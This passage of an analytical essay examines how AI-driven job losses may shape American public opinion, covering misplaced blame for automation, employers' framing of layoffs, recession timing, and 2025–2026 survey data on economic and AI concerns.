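If people who lose their jobs return to their earlier views once they are back at work, the effect of AI job losses on opinion depends mostly on how long people stay unemployed. Someone who finds a similar job in three months will probably behave like the people in Margalit's study. A translator or junior programmer whose whole occupation is shrinking may not find a similar job, and their change of view could last for years. However, Margalit measured opinions on welfare, and a person can want better unemployment benefits without wanting to slow down AI.

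### Who gets the blame

People often don't blame automation for the jobs lost to it. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running national survey, people whose jobs are easier to automate are more likely to oppose trade deals and immigration, and the usual explanations of those views don't fully account for the difference. The political scientist Diana Mutz has found that Americans tend to blame trade for manufacturing job losses that economists attribute mostly to automation.

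One weakness of this evidence is that the same factory job can be easy both to automate and to move abroad, so a machinist who opposes trade deals may be right about the threat to their job. Still, there are good reasons to expect some misplaced blame. People readily blame outsiders for economic trouble, and politicians can offer them a tariff or a border wall, but few politicians have ever campaigned against industrial robots.

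Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) describes three experiments on raising people's awareness of workplace automation. Greater awareness did not reduce their opposition to globalization or increase their support for policies that would prepare workers for automation.

AI may be different because seven in ten Americans already expect it to reduce job opportunities, which was never true of welding robots. The companies selling it also have famous owners whom voters can dislike personally. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, examines whether AI could provoke the kind of backlash that globalization did. In their conjoint experiment, 6,000 people judged scenarios whose features, such as effects on jobs and prices, varied at random. The paper describes attitudes to AI and to globalization as having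 common foundations, which would make a similar backlash at least possible.

Employers will have a lot of influence over whom people blame for layoffs, because workers may never find out the real reason. In 2025 American companies attributed about 55,000 of roughly 1.2 million announced job cuts to AI, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That is under 5%, but the true share could be higher or lower. A company that over-hired may say that AI has made it more efficient because investors like to hear that. A company that replaced people with software may say it is restructuring because customers dislike hearing about AI replacing workers.

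A downturn would make it harder to tell whether AI caused a job loss. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that since the 1980s, routine jobs in the United States have disappeared mostly during recessions and not come back afterwards. Firms seem to put off replacing people until bad times force them to cut costs. If they do the same with AI, many of the losses will come in a recession that started for some other reason, and people will reasonably blame whatever started it.

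Americans currently have many things besides AI to blame for a weak economy. In early October 2026, 65% of them, including 35% of Republicans, said President Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and 56% expected tariffs to do the country more harm than good. They could also blame the war with Iran and the price of petrol. AI would become the obvious explanation only later, if prices fell and business recovered but employers still weren't hiring.

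A direct test would follow people who lost their jobs in 2025 and 2026, ask them what they blame, and compare their answers with what their employers did. Asking the whole public is a poor substitute, since most people have never lost a job to AI and would only be repeating what they had heard.

### Does economic strain compete with concern about AI?

In Pew's survey of early October 2026, only 21% of Americans rated the economy as excellent or good. In the same survey, 74% were very concerned about energy prices, 50% about AI's role in the economy and 48% about people being unable to find jobs.

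In the three months since July, concern about AI had held steady while worry about energy prices jumped, worry about food and consumer goods rose by 7 points, and worry about jobs rose by 4. Hardship therefore did not visibly raise or lower concern about AI, though the two effects may have cancelled out. The September warnings from inside the AI industry might also have masked a decline.

Concern about AI also reflects more than Democrats' dissatisfaction with the economy under a Republican president. Democrats were 25 points more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about people being able to find work, but 15 points more likely to be very concerned about AI. Of the seven economic worries in the survey, only the stock market divided the parties less.

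The best evidence that economic hardship adds to concern about AI comes from young people. AP reports that in Gallup's 2025 survey of 107 countries, about a third of younger Americans named economic problems or affordability as the country's most important problem, compared with 13% of those aged 55 and over. Wariness of AI has also grown most among young adults since 2023. A 24-year-old who can't afford rent and can't find a first job has good reason to resent a technology that might take a later one. But these figures compare age groups, so they don't show that the same individuals hold both worries. Pollsters could test the link in France and Germany, which had no similar age gap on affordability, by checking whether young people there have also become more wary of AI.

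Concern about people finding work has risen from 29% in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, to 48%. AI may not explain all of the increase, because 9 points of it came between January and September 2024, when concern rose among both parties and the general mood about AI was flat. Over the same four years, concern about energy prices fell from 69% to 43% as bills came down, then rose to 74%, whereas concern about jobs has been climbing, with small pauses, for more than three years.
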